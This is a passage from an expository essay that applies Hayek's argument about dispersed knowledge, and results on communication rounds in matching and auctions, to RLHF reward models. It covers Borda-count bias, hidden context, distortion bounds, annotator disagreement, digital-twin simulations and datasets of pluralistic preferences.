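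Everyone in this example knows their own preferences perfectly, but they cannot tell which of their 101 acceptable items is worth mentioning, because that depends on other people's lists. Similarly, before the price of tin changes, Hayek's manufacturer knows exactly how the workshop uses tin but does not know that anyone else has begun to need it.

A second round solves the problem. People can now see that the popular items have gone, so each person still waiting has at most one item left on their list and names it if there is one. The number of people the centre satisfies rises from about 300 to more than 6,000.

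Dobzinski and colleagues give a general procedure of this kind. In each round, everyone who still has no item picks one at random from the remaining items they would accept, and names it. After *k* rounds with *n* people, the factor is at worst about *n*^(1/(*k*+1)). For a million people, that is 1,000 after one round, 100 after two and 10 after five.

An auction like the one in the four-person example gets closer to the best assignment. Prices start at zero and rise in steps of δ, and people stop asking for an item when its price reaches 1. In each round, everyone without an item names one at random from a list of their cheapest acceptable items. Either others have already taken at least half the items on the list, or the person has at least an even chance of getting one and raising its price. A list can halve only about log *n* times at each price, and each price can rise only 1/δ times.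 The auction therefore comes within a factor of about 1 + δ of the best assignment after a number of rounds proportional to log *n*/δ².

The number of rounds grows slowly, as log *n*, but it can still be large. The auction runs for 2 log *n*/δ² rounds, or about 4,000 for a million people and δ = 0.1. Even so, each person would send at most about 80,000 bits, compared with a million for the full list. *Scalable Auction Algorithms for Bipartite Maximum Matching Problems* (2023) extends the method to people who want some items more than others. The number of rounds is still proportional to log *n*, but it is multiplied by at least 1/ε⁷, where ε is the allowed error. For an error of 10%, 1/ε⁷ is ten million. These are worst-case guarantees, and an ordinary case could finish much sooner.

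### How many rounds are unavoidable

The 2013 bounds left open whether two or three rounds might always be enough. Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* that no fixed number is enough when messages are short. The number of rounds needed to stay within any constant factor of the best assignment grows at least as fast as log log *n*, and they suspected that the true rate was log *n*.

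*Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) studies procedures that assign items by asking people which available item they would take first. With *n* people and about one question per person per round, a procedure needs about log *n*/log log *n* rounds to satisfy a fixed fraction of the number of people the best assignment would satisfy. The same number of rounds, up to a constant factor, is enough to satisfy nearly half that number. For a million people, the formula gives about five. These results depend on procedures that make random choices. Without them, the number of rounds grows roughly with √*n*.

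Assadi (2017), in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, established a similar limit for auctions in which people want bundles but never value two sets of items together at more than the sum of their separate values. Dobzinski and colleagues had already shown that a single round fails badly in this setting unless the messages are very long. Assadi proved that any procedure with messages of manageable length needs at least about log *m*/log log *m* rounds for *m* items. *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets* (2022) adds that some interaction is still necessary when both sides of the market can send messages, as colleges and applicants can.

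The gap is widest when the assignment must be the best possible. *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* (2022) considers information split between two parties. If only one may send a message, its length has to grow with *n*², whereas if they may talk for *n* rounds, the total communication grows only a little faster than *n*.

### Are records a single report?

A set of comparisons collected before training has the same limitation as the single report. Annotators can't adjust their answers to what others have said or to what the centre still needs to know, because they see neither. Suppose the centre in the four-person example had records of a thousand earlier choices by each person, and that A was always available and always chosen. These records would be no more useful than the single report, because they wouldn't include anyone's second choice.

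In another way the records are worse than the messages in the theorem, because someone who clicks on a video is not composing a message to anyone. The theorem's bounds hold even though people know how the centre will use their messages and can word them as helpfully as a short message allows.

The comparison has limits, because the bounds concern the length of the message, and a platform may have many thousands of events for each user. If these showed whether each person would accept each item, the centre could work out the best assignment without asking anyone. Some records also contain traces of earlier interaction. A grocer's sales records show what customers bought when their usual brand had sold out or gone up in price, which is the information missing from a thousand choices of A. For the same reason, a company can learn more from varying what it offers than from recording the same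 choice again.

Offline RLHF is much closer to Dobzinski and colleagues' model of planning than a feed that updates all day is, although retraining adds rounds too. But a feed gives its users a second round only if what it shows them reflects what other people wanted in the first round. Repeatedly showing everyone the most popular item would not do that.

### Scarcity and prior knowledge

The bounds on matching depend on scarcity. If A were a song, the centre could give it to all four people after a single report. A chatbot's answer doesn't run out either, so the theorem gives no reason to think that one round of comparisons is too few to learn which answers people like. The theorem is more relevant to systems that recommend jobs, flats, restaurant tables or routes through a city, where an option runs out or gets worse if everyone is sent to it.

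A chatbot company faces a different problem when it chooses one set of default behaviours for all its users. These defaults are closer to what economists call a public good, since everybody gets the same ones and one person's use takes nothing from another's. Maskin notes that markets do not provide public goods well, and that Hayek accepted this. The theorem that markets need the fewest messages doesn't cover such goods.

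The bounds also describe worst cases. Any way of composing short reports fails for some set of preferences, but such preferences may be rare. Nisan and Segal also found distributions of preferences for which the amount of communication required remains exponential on average, though they did not claim that these distributions were realistic.

People may need to communicate much less if they already know what others generally want. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a result by Michal Feldman and others about the same kind of bundle auction that Assadi studied. If each person's preferences come independently from a distribution that everybody knows, one round is enough to achieve at least half of the best total value on average. People use this knowledge to decide how much to bid on each item, and each item goes to the highest bidder.

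A model trained on millions of people could plausibly supply that kind of knowledge. In the example with 10,000 people, a centre that already knew the 200 popular items could ask everyone to name something else, and would then need one round instead of two. This is the most serious objection to using the theorem against preference models, because popularity is easy to learn from records.

But the centre has to know it before people answer, because the bidders in Feldman's auction use the distributions to choose their bids, and the centre in the example uses its knowledge to ask a better question. A centre that learns the 200 popular items afterwards will know that most of its reports are useless, but still won't know who wants which rare item, unless something else in the records shows this.

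It also matters that preferences are independent, meaning that once people know the distributions, one person's preferences give no further information about another's. Preferences are often related in ways that a central model can learn, for example because people of the same age like similar music. A shared cause that is missing from the model's data is harder to handle. If a bridge closes one morning, thousands of drivers want the same detour at once, and last month's records are little help in predicting it. Assadi points out that the guarantee of one-round procedures like Feldman's cannot extend to related preferences in general.

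Nisan and Segal found that when two people have unrestricted preferences over bundles, achieving 99.5% of the best value on average can take exponentially many messages, even if their preferences are drawn independently.

All these results assume that people follow the procedure honestly. Erika and Peter would need only one message each to settle who should have the piano, but Erika gains by overstating its value and Peter by understating it. In the Nobel Prize account, if each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best arrangement leads to a sale only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. Some sales that would benefit both of them therefore never happen, however easy it is to communicate.

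### Interaction without a market

Dobzinski and colleagues describe their results as supporting Hayek, but in a footnote they exclude the kind of planning Lange proposed. Such a planner can essentially simulate a market, and so can gather information as well as a market can. Their theorem therefore counts against planners who decide after collecting one report from each person, regardless of who owns the factories. It gives no reason to prefer private ownership to a planning board that can question people repeatedly.

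Hayek's 1940 objections, that the Board would be slow and its prices coarse, are a separate matter, and the number of rounds affects only the speed. A few thousand rounds would have taken a ministry working by post several lifetimes. Computers could run them in minutes if software answered for each person, but that software would need to know what the person wants. If people have to answer for themselves, even five rounds may be more than they will put up with, which is a practical problem for systems that ask their users. In the four-person example, either a market or a ministry could raise the price of A, as long as the other three then get another chance to answer.

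## Circumstances that the record leaves out

In the matching examples, people's preferences were fixed, and the only difficulty was how much of them a message could hold. Records of choices also leave out the circumstances that made a choice good. When the woman with the broken oven rejects the baked pasta, the centre records her rejection but not that her oven is broken.

Siththaranjan and colleagues express this by writing a person's utility as *u(a, z)*, where *a* is the answer and *z* is the hidden context. The hidden context includes the oven, an annotator's income, the day of the week and the instructions the annotator was following. It also includes lapses of attention, so it is broader than Hayek's local knowledge. A standard reward model doesn't receive *z*, so it gives each answer one score, *û(a)*, for all circumstances.

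### What the single score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training makes *û(a)* rank answers by Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule, rather than by their average utility over all the people and circumstances in the data. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. If it beats one of two rivals 90% of the time and the other 40% of the time, its Borda count is 65%.

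Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores settle when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all rivals, equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the highest scores must belong to the answers that won most often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

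The theorem assumes that there are unlimited comparisons between evenly chosen pairs and that training can adjust each answer's score separately. A real reward model computes all its scores with one network, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for simple linear reward models in which the model scores one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other.

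Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an assistant that helps American students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the users have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer the answer without the grant information, valuing it at 1 and the answer with the information at 0.9. The other 20% badly need the information and value the answer with it at 1 and the answer without it at 0. The average utility is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92 with the information and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 without it. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the one without the information wins 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those 80-to-20 odds into a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39,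 in favour of leaving the information out.

The next stage of training can widen this gap. Suppose the starting chatbot mentions the grant half the time. Under Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, the trained chatbot mentions it 20% of the time if the drift penalty τ is 1, and about once in a thousand answers if τ is 0.2.

### Why more comparisons do not help

Now suppose the 20% want the grant information only slightly, so that the answer without it is worth 0.9 to them instead of 0. Leaving it out is then better on average, 0.98 to 0.92. The company would receive the same votes as before, 80 to 20. Ten million more comparisons would measure the 80% more precisely but would not show which of the two situations the company is in.

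Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons, each made in a new and unrecorded context, can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited data. Hayek's essay lacked a proof of this kind, but this one covers only one kind of record. In the college example, adding a single column for income could solve the problem.

The result also uses average utility as the standard, which assumes that one student's need and another's annoyance can be measured on the same scale. Prices would not provide that scale. The students who most need the grant can least afford to pay for information about it, so a market might also serve the 80% first. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always desirable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

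Hidden context is often harmless. If it shifts the utility of each answer by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, the Borda count and the average utility normally rank the answers in the same order. Ordinary carelessness might have this effect. The grant information is different because its value varies much more between users than the value of most other answers does.

An answer can lose even when most people prefer it to each of its rivals. In an example from the same paper, 60% of people value answer *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A larger group, 90% of people, including everyone who likes *a*, values answer *b* at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everyone values answer *c* at 2. Answer *a* has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for *b* and 2 for *c*, and beats each rival 60% of the time. But *b* beats *c* 90% of the time and *a* 40% of the time.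 Its average win rate is 65%, higher than *a*'s 60%, so the model ranks *b* first.

Without *c* in the comparisons, *a* would have won, so the ranking depends partly on which answers the developers happened to compare. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, and that a chatbot easily produces many paraphrases. They also describe the criticism that Borda favours bland answers that most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

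Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. Majority voting would put *a* first here, but it would remove the 20% from the data in the college example.

### A reason to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by lying under the Borda count, and the theorem implies that annotators can too. In the last example, the annotators who like *a* best prefer *b* to *c*. But *b* is the main rival of *a*, and it comes first because of its wins over *c*. If slightly more than 10% of all annotators falsely choose *c* over *b*, the average for *b* falls below 60% and *a* comes first.

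In this case the lie raises average utility from 2.8 to 6. The centre could not tell it from a harmful lie, because it receives only the votes. With only two answers, no one would gain by lying, and the low-income students could not exaggerate their need, since they already choose the grant answer every time.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats misreporting as less of a concern when there are very many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. That seems right for a paid annotator who sees a few pairs and doesn't know which answers compete. An organised group rating answers to one political question would find it easier to sway the result by misreporting.

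Methods designed for annotators who disagree can also be manipulated by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines one that tries to make the worst-off annotator as well off as possible. In its example, honest reports lead to an answer worth 1/2 to each of two annotators. By misreporting, the first can obtain an answer worth 3/4 to them but only 3/8 to the second.

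### How far the result can fall short

The college example assumed that people always pick the answer they like better. In practice their choices are inconsistent, especially when the difference is small, and the inconsistency gives the centre some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the utility gap multiplied by β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

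More reliable choices can make the data less useful. If β is 1, the 80% choose the answer without grant information only about 52% of the time, and the 20% choose it 27% of the time. That answer wins 47% of all comparisons, so the model correctly favours including the information. If β is 10, choices are more reliable. The 80% then choose the answer without the information 73% of the time and the 20% almost never do, so it wins 58% of all comparisons and the model is wrong again.

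Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this model to calculate how bad the outcome can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

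(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof constructs a population whose votes give no information about which answer is best. With β at 10, suppose one person in 21 gets a utility of 1 from a special answer and 0 from every other, while the remaining 20 get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The enthusiast chooses the special answer practically every time, which is 50 percentage points above an even split. Each of the other 20 chooses it 2.5 points less than half the time. The enthusiast's preference is 100 times as strong as anyone else's but moves the votes only 20 times as much, so the other 20 cancel it and every pair of answers comes out even. The special answer has about five times the average utility of any other, but the centre can only guess which one it is.

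RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a drift penalty, its distortion for large β is at least about β and at most about β²/4. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly everyone likes answer *c* best and slightly prefers *a* to *b*, while a tiny minority likes only *b*. Almost all the comparisons involve *c*. Because of the minority, *b* wins a few of these, while *a* wins hardly any, so the reward model scores *b* above *a*. But the starting chatbot almost never produces *c*, and the limit on drift keeps it from learning to. That leaves *a* and *b*, and the trained chatbot produces *b*, which nearly everyone likes less.

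This example depends on developers comparing answers very different from those the chatbot normally gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared answers match the chatbot's normal ones. They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score.

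All these figures are for the worst case and are a poor guide to the typical loss. In the college example, the best average is only 1.15 times the trained model's.

### More questions for the same person

If one person makes the same noisy choice many times, the proportions show how strong their preference is. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) asked how many repetitions a centre needs to rank chatbots by average utility. The answer depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between any two chatbots. For each person and task, the repetitions needed grow with 1/Δ² under a simple method, but only with about log(1/Δ) under the best methods. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires 10,000 repetitions with the simple method and about 5 with the best ones. One method varies the number of repetitions at random and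 needs only a constant number on average.

Existing records are thin by this standard. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Users cast fewer than three votes each on average, and a user's votes were not necessarily on the same task.

Repetition also works only if people's answers vary. A student who cannot afford college without a grant will choose the grant answer every time, and so will a student who mildly but consistently prefers it. Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to learn more from each annotator. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two different comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

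### Detecting what is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a fix that requires no new data. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version learns the average and spread of those scores, and another learns a probability for each of ten possible scores. A wide spread suggests that something outside the model's inputs affects how people judge the answer.

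The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that a model could not guess the standard from the question. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. For the version with an average and a spread, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. This drop showed that the method could detect a mix of standards without being given labels for them.

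The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. The ten-score version did so 13% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. It correctly recognised helpful answers to ordinary questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

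But a wide spread could come from differences in income, conflicting instructions or careless annotators, and someone has to investigate which. Marking down answers that divide people makes sense for instructions on cutting down a stop sign, one of the test prompts, but it could also suppress the grant information. The proof about unlimited data also still applies, because the method learns from the same comparisons.

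### Giving the model personal details

The more direct fix is to move facts from *z* into the model's inputs. If the college assistant knew each student's income, it could give the grant information only to the 20%. Average utility would rise to 1, compared with 0.92 for the best single answer.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that uses what a chatbot company already knows about its users, such as their settings and saved conversations. Developers choose a list of groups, which may overlap, and the method learns from one comparison per user. It comes close to the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, versus 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

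The gain depends on the groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the distortion can approach 1. If the known facts are unrelated to what people want, the worst case is no better than before. Someone also has to name the groups in advance, which requires suspecting that income matters to a question about college. A company that hadn't thought of income would be like Gogoll's software developer, who didn't know which details mattered.

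A language model may not need a list of relevant details, because it can read a long description of someone and identify the relevant ones. Researchers have tested this by building simulations of particular people, often called "digital twins", and comparing the simulations' answers with the people's own.

### How well simulations match real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. They originally reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, so the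 figure is not the share of answers that were right. Simulations given only demographic details scored about 70% on this measure.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the plain accuracy. Simulations based on the interviews matched 69.4% of people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

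Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would have matched 59.3% of participants' answers. That is about 75% of the participants' own consistency, so a figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Adding demographic details raised the match rate by only about one percentage point. The interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

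Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the participants' own consistency (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026), but they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation.

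The accuracy score measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833 out of 1. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable, but each has its own baselines.

| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: share of exact matches | Peng and colleagues: closeness, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
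| Nothing (random answers) | 35% | 0.629 |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | not reported |
| A language model told nothing about the person | not reported | 0.734 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | not reported |

In the study by Peng and colleagues, adding hundreds of personal answers to demographic details improved the closeness of the twins' answers to the real people's by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The personal answers helped more in telling people apart, raising the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's from 0.15 to 0.20. If two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 are as far off as twins that both answer 3, but only the first pair has the order right.

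Park and colleagues may have found a larger benefit because they used a newer model and asked mostly about lasting attitudes, which a life story or another survey can reveal. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new questions on varied subjects. They also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a November study of personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to those they would make for people in general, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

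On social attitudes, the best simulations now come fairly close to people's own consistency, which weakens the premise that the person holds facts the centre lacks. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by training a smaller model on other people's interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. The same training with only demographic details reached 62.2%, so most of the gain came from knowing the individual.

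The simulations could often infer answers that people had not given in their interviews. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy was still 67.1% when the model had only a random fifth of the transcript. This kind of knowledge is therefore much easier to pass on than Hayek could have expected.

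Personal data did not help predict choices with real consequences. Participants also played five economic games for money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than predicting the average choice, which was off by 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 after two weeks, which means people were fairly consistent in ways the model failed to predict. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to make more calculating choices than people do, so the interviews may not have lacked the relevant facts.

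The survey questions also favour the centrally learned model, because they cover opinions and habits that mostly last for weeks. A recipe request can depend on something that happened an hour ago, such as the oven breaking, which even a detailed interview from last month would not include.

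## What disagreement among annotators shows

Unlike the survey participants, who answered questions about their own lives, annotators who supply comparisons for RLHF mostly judge answers to strangers' questions. They often disagree, and any disagreement could reflect the scattered knowledge Hayek described, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement does.

One question in these datasets is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses things to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Annotators might disagree about these answers because some are tired and click carelessly. The question is also ambiguous, since it could be read as a request for a recommendation or for advice on how to choose. Annotators who read it the same way may still have different values, in a broad sense that includes a taste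 for thorough or brief answers. Their circumstances may also differ, since someone who has to buy a birthday present tomorrow has more use for the long answer than someone who is only curious.

Of these sources of disagreement, only differing circumstances illustrate Hayek's point. Carelessness isn't knowledge, and the centre could resolve an ambiguous question by asking what the person meant. Differing values are dispersed too, because people know their own best. But values usually last longer than circumstances such as needing a birthday present, so a centre that has learned them once can keep using them.

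### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets whose creators had previously published only the annotators' combined verdicts. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. They could call one answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners, unless all their preferences were slight. By this count, 39% of the pairs diverged. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, 24% of 12,000 pairs diverged.

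The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
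| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Whether or how to refuse (four causes) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that factors such as style and unclear requests influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that annotators' mistakes explain few of them. This is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own judgments of why other people disagreed, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, they could easily attribute the disagreement to length even when an annotator chose for some other reason.

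Among the causes of disagreement, technical level comes closest to local knowledge, because which explanation of Schrödinger's cat helps someone depends on how much physics they already know. It appears in only a tenth of the diverging pairs. Readers' circumstances may also cause some disagreements over length, since a person reading on a phone in a shop wants fewer words, but the datasets don't show how often this happens.

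Reward models handled these pairs badly. The researchers trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores to predict how good annotators would find each answer. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than for a tie. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to favour one answer almost as strongly as if the annotators had agreed on it.

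A model that learned from each annotator separately and predicted a spread of scores, much like the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, was better than standard models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. It scored 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Noise and what averaging removes

Many developers treat disagreement as noise and combine annotators' judgments to remove it. Asking the same person twice is one way to check whether it is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had originally found it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had found it only slightly better.

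If all annotators had the same tastes and differed only because they chose inconsistently, two people would disagree as often as one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. For strong preferences, that is about 26% of the time. At that rate, four annotators would fail to be unanimous on roughly half of all pairs, so the 39% in MultiPref is not high enough to rule out noise. The comparison is rough, because the consistency figures come from ten people doing a different task, and the 39% leaves out pairs on which all preferences were slight. Carelessness is harder to accept as an explanation for cases where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, which happened on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of those in HelpSteer2.

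Averaging annotators' ratings removes a lot of noise. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) examined outsiders' ratings of how satisfying a conversation with a recommender was. One person's rating had a reliability of 0.30, where 1 would mean no noise, and averaging several people's ratings raised it to 0.69. Higher reliability means that another panel of outsiders would be more likely to give similar ratings, but both panels could still be wrong about how satisfied the person who had the conversation was.

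If dissent were only noise, developers should also lose little by discarding it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on gender-related topics for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters of the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways, and measured how much less toxic the models became.

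Keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, by 0.242 on the study's measure. Averaging the ratings for each answer was nearly as good, at 0.229. Taking a majority vote reduced toxicity by 0.158, and using one randomly chosen rater's score reduced it by 0.146. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039, no doubt partly because so few answers were left.

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries information. The result for averaging complicates that conclusion, because an average discards who dissented and how the ratings were spread, though it keeps some of the strength of the dissent. If two people rate an answer 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the average is 3, while a majority vote gives 2 and the third rating has no effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority voting but much weaker evidence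 against averaging. Because most users would want lower toxicity, the experiment also doesn't show which method suits people who want different things.

### Values that one model cannot satisfy

Some disagreement varies with annotators' gender, race and politics, which random noise would not. In the same study, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These differences carried over into the models. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. A company's choice of annotators therefore partly determines how its chatbot behaves,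 even if the company doesn't intend it to.

The centre still learns little about a particular person from knowing their group. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of each group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44. Two women, or two liberals, often disagreed, so a separate model for each group would still miss much of the disagreement within it.

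People may also accept answers they would not rank first, but a forced choice does not record this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions, many of them about culture, religion or politics. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. One example in the paper is the date of independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and at first Singapore, was formed in 1963. Both dates are acceptable, and someone from Sabah might well expect the later one.

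The 79% is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had at least two majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some of them appeal to coherent local or cultural considerations that random clicking would not produce. With 20 participants, the study can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The date example also involves ambiguity as much as values, and a chatbot could settle it by giving both dates.

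Annotators can show a difference in values only if the answers they choose from differ on those values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers selected to reflect different values. For example, the answers to "I'm struggling with a loss" might offer religious comfort or secular advice. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same questions to 21 language models, whose English answers were almost all secular and focused on individual self-expression. These answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

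Developers normally produce the answers for a comparison by sampling from such models. Only 15% of typical sets of four included an answer that reflected traditional values. Annotators shown four secular answers may all agree on the best one, but the centre would not learn which of them wanted religious comfort. When the researchers told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. In tests with simulated annotators, training on ordinary answers barely moved a model towards the values those annotators favoured. After training on the more varied answers, models reflected those values better than their original versions did about 70 to 90% of the time.

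The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. Annotators also explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so the dataset shows directly how people differ. But the researchers had specified these prompts in advance, so the questions did not come from the annotators' own needs.

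In PRISM, the older collection with the question about the South African president, 1,500 participants from 75 countries put their own questions to the chatbots. They knew why they were asking, and they judged the answers themselves. But only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so researchers cannot tell from PRISM whether someone else would have chosen differently. To separate values from circumstances, they would need to know both what the person asking preferred, as in PRISM, and how other people judged answers to the same question, as in the newer dataset.

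People who regard disagreement among annotators as legitimate usually propose either a voting rule or several models. Dai and Fleisig divide learning from preferences into predicting how people would judge new answers and deciding how to combine conflicting judgments. They argue that developers have worked almost exclusively on prediction. If everyone must get the same answer, someone has to choose how to combine the judgments, and using a standard reward model in effect means choosing the Borda count. If answers can differ, several models, or one that adapts to its user, could give religious comfort to those who want it and secular advice to the rest. Both remedies can work for values that annotators and users share, but they can't supply a fact that no annotator knew.

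### Judging for a stranger

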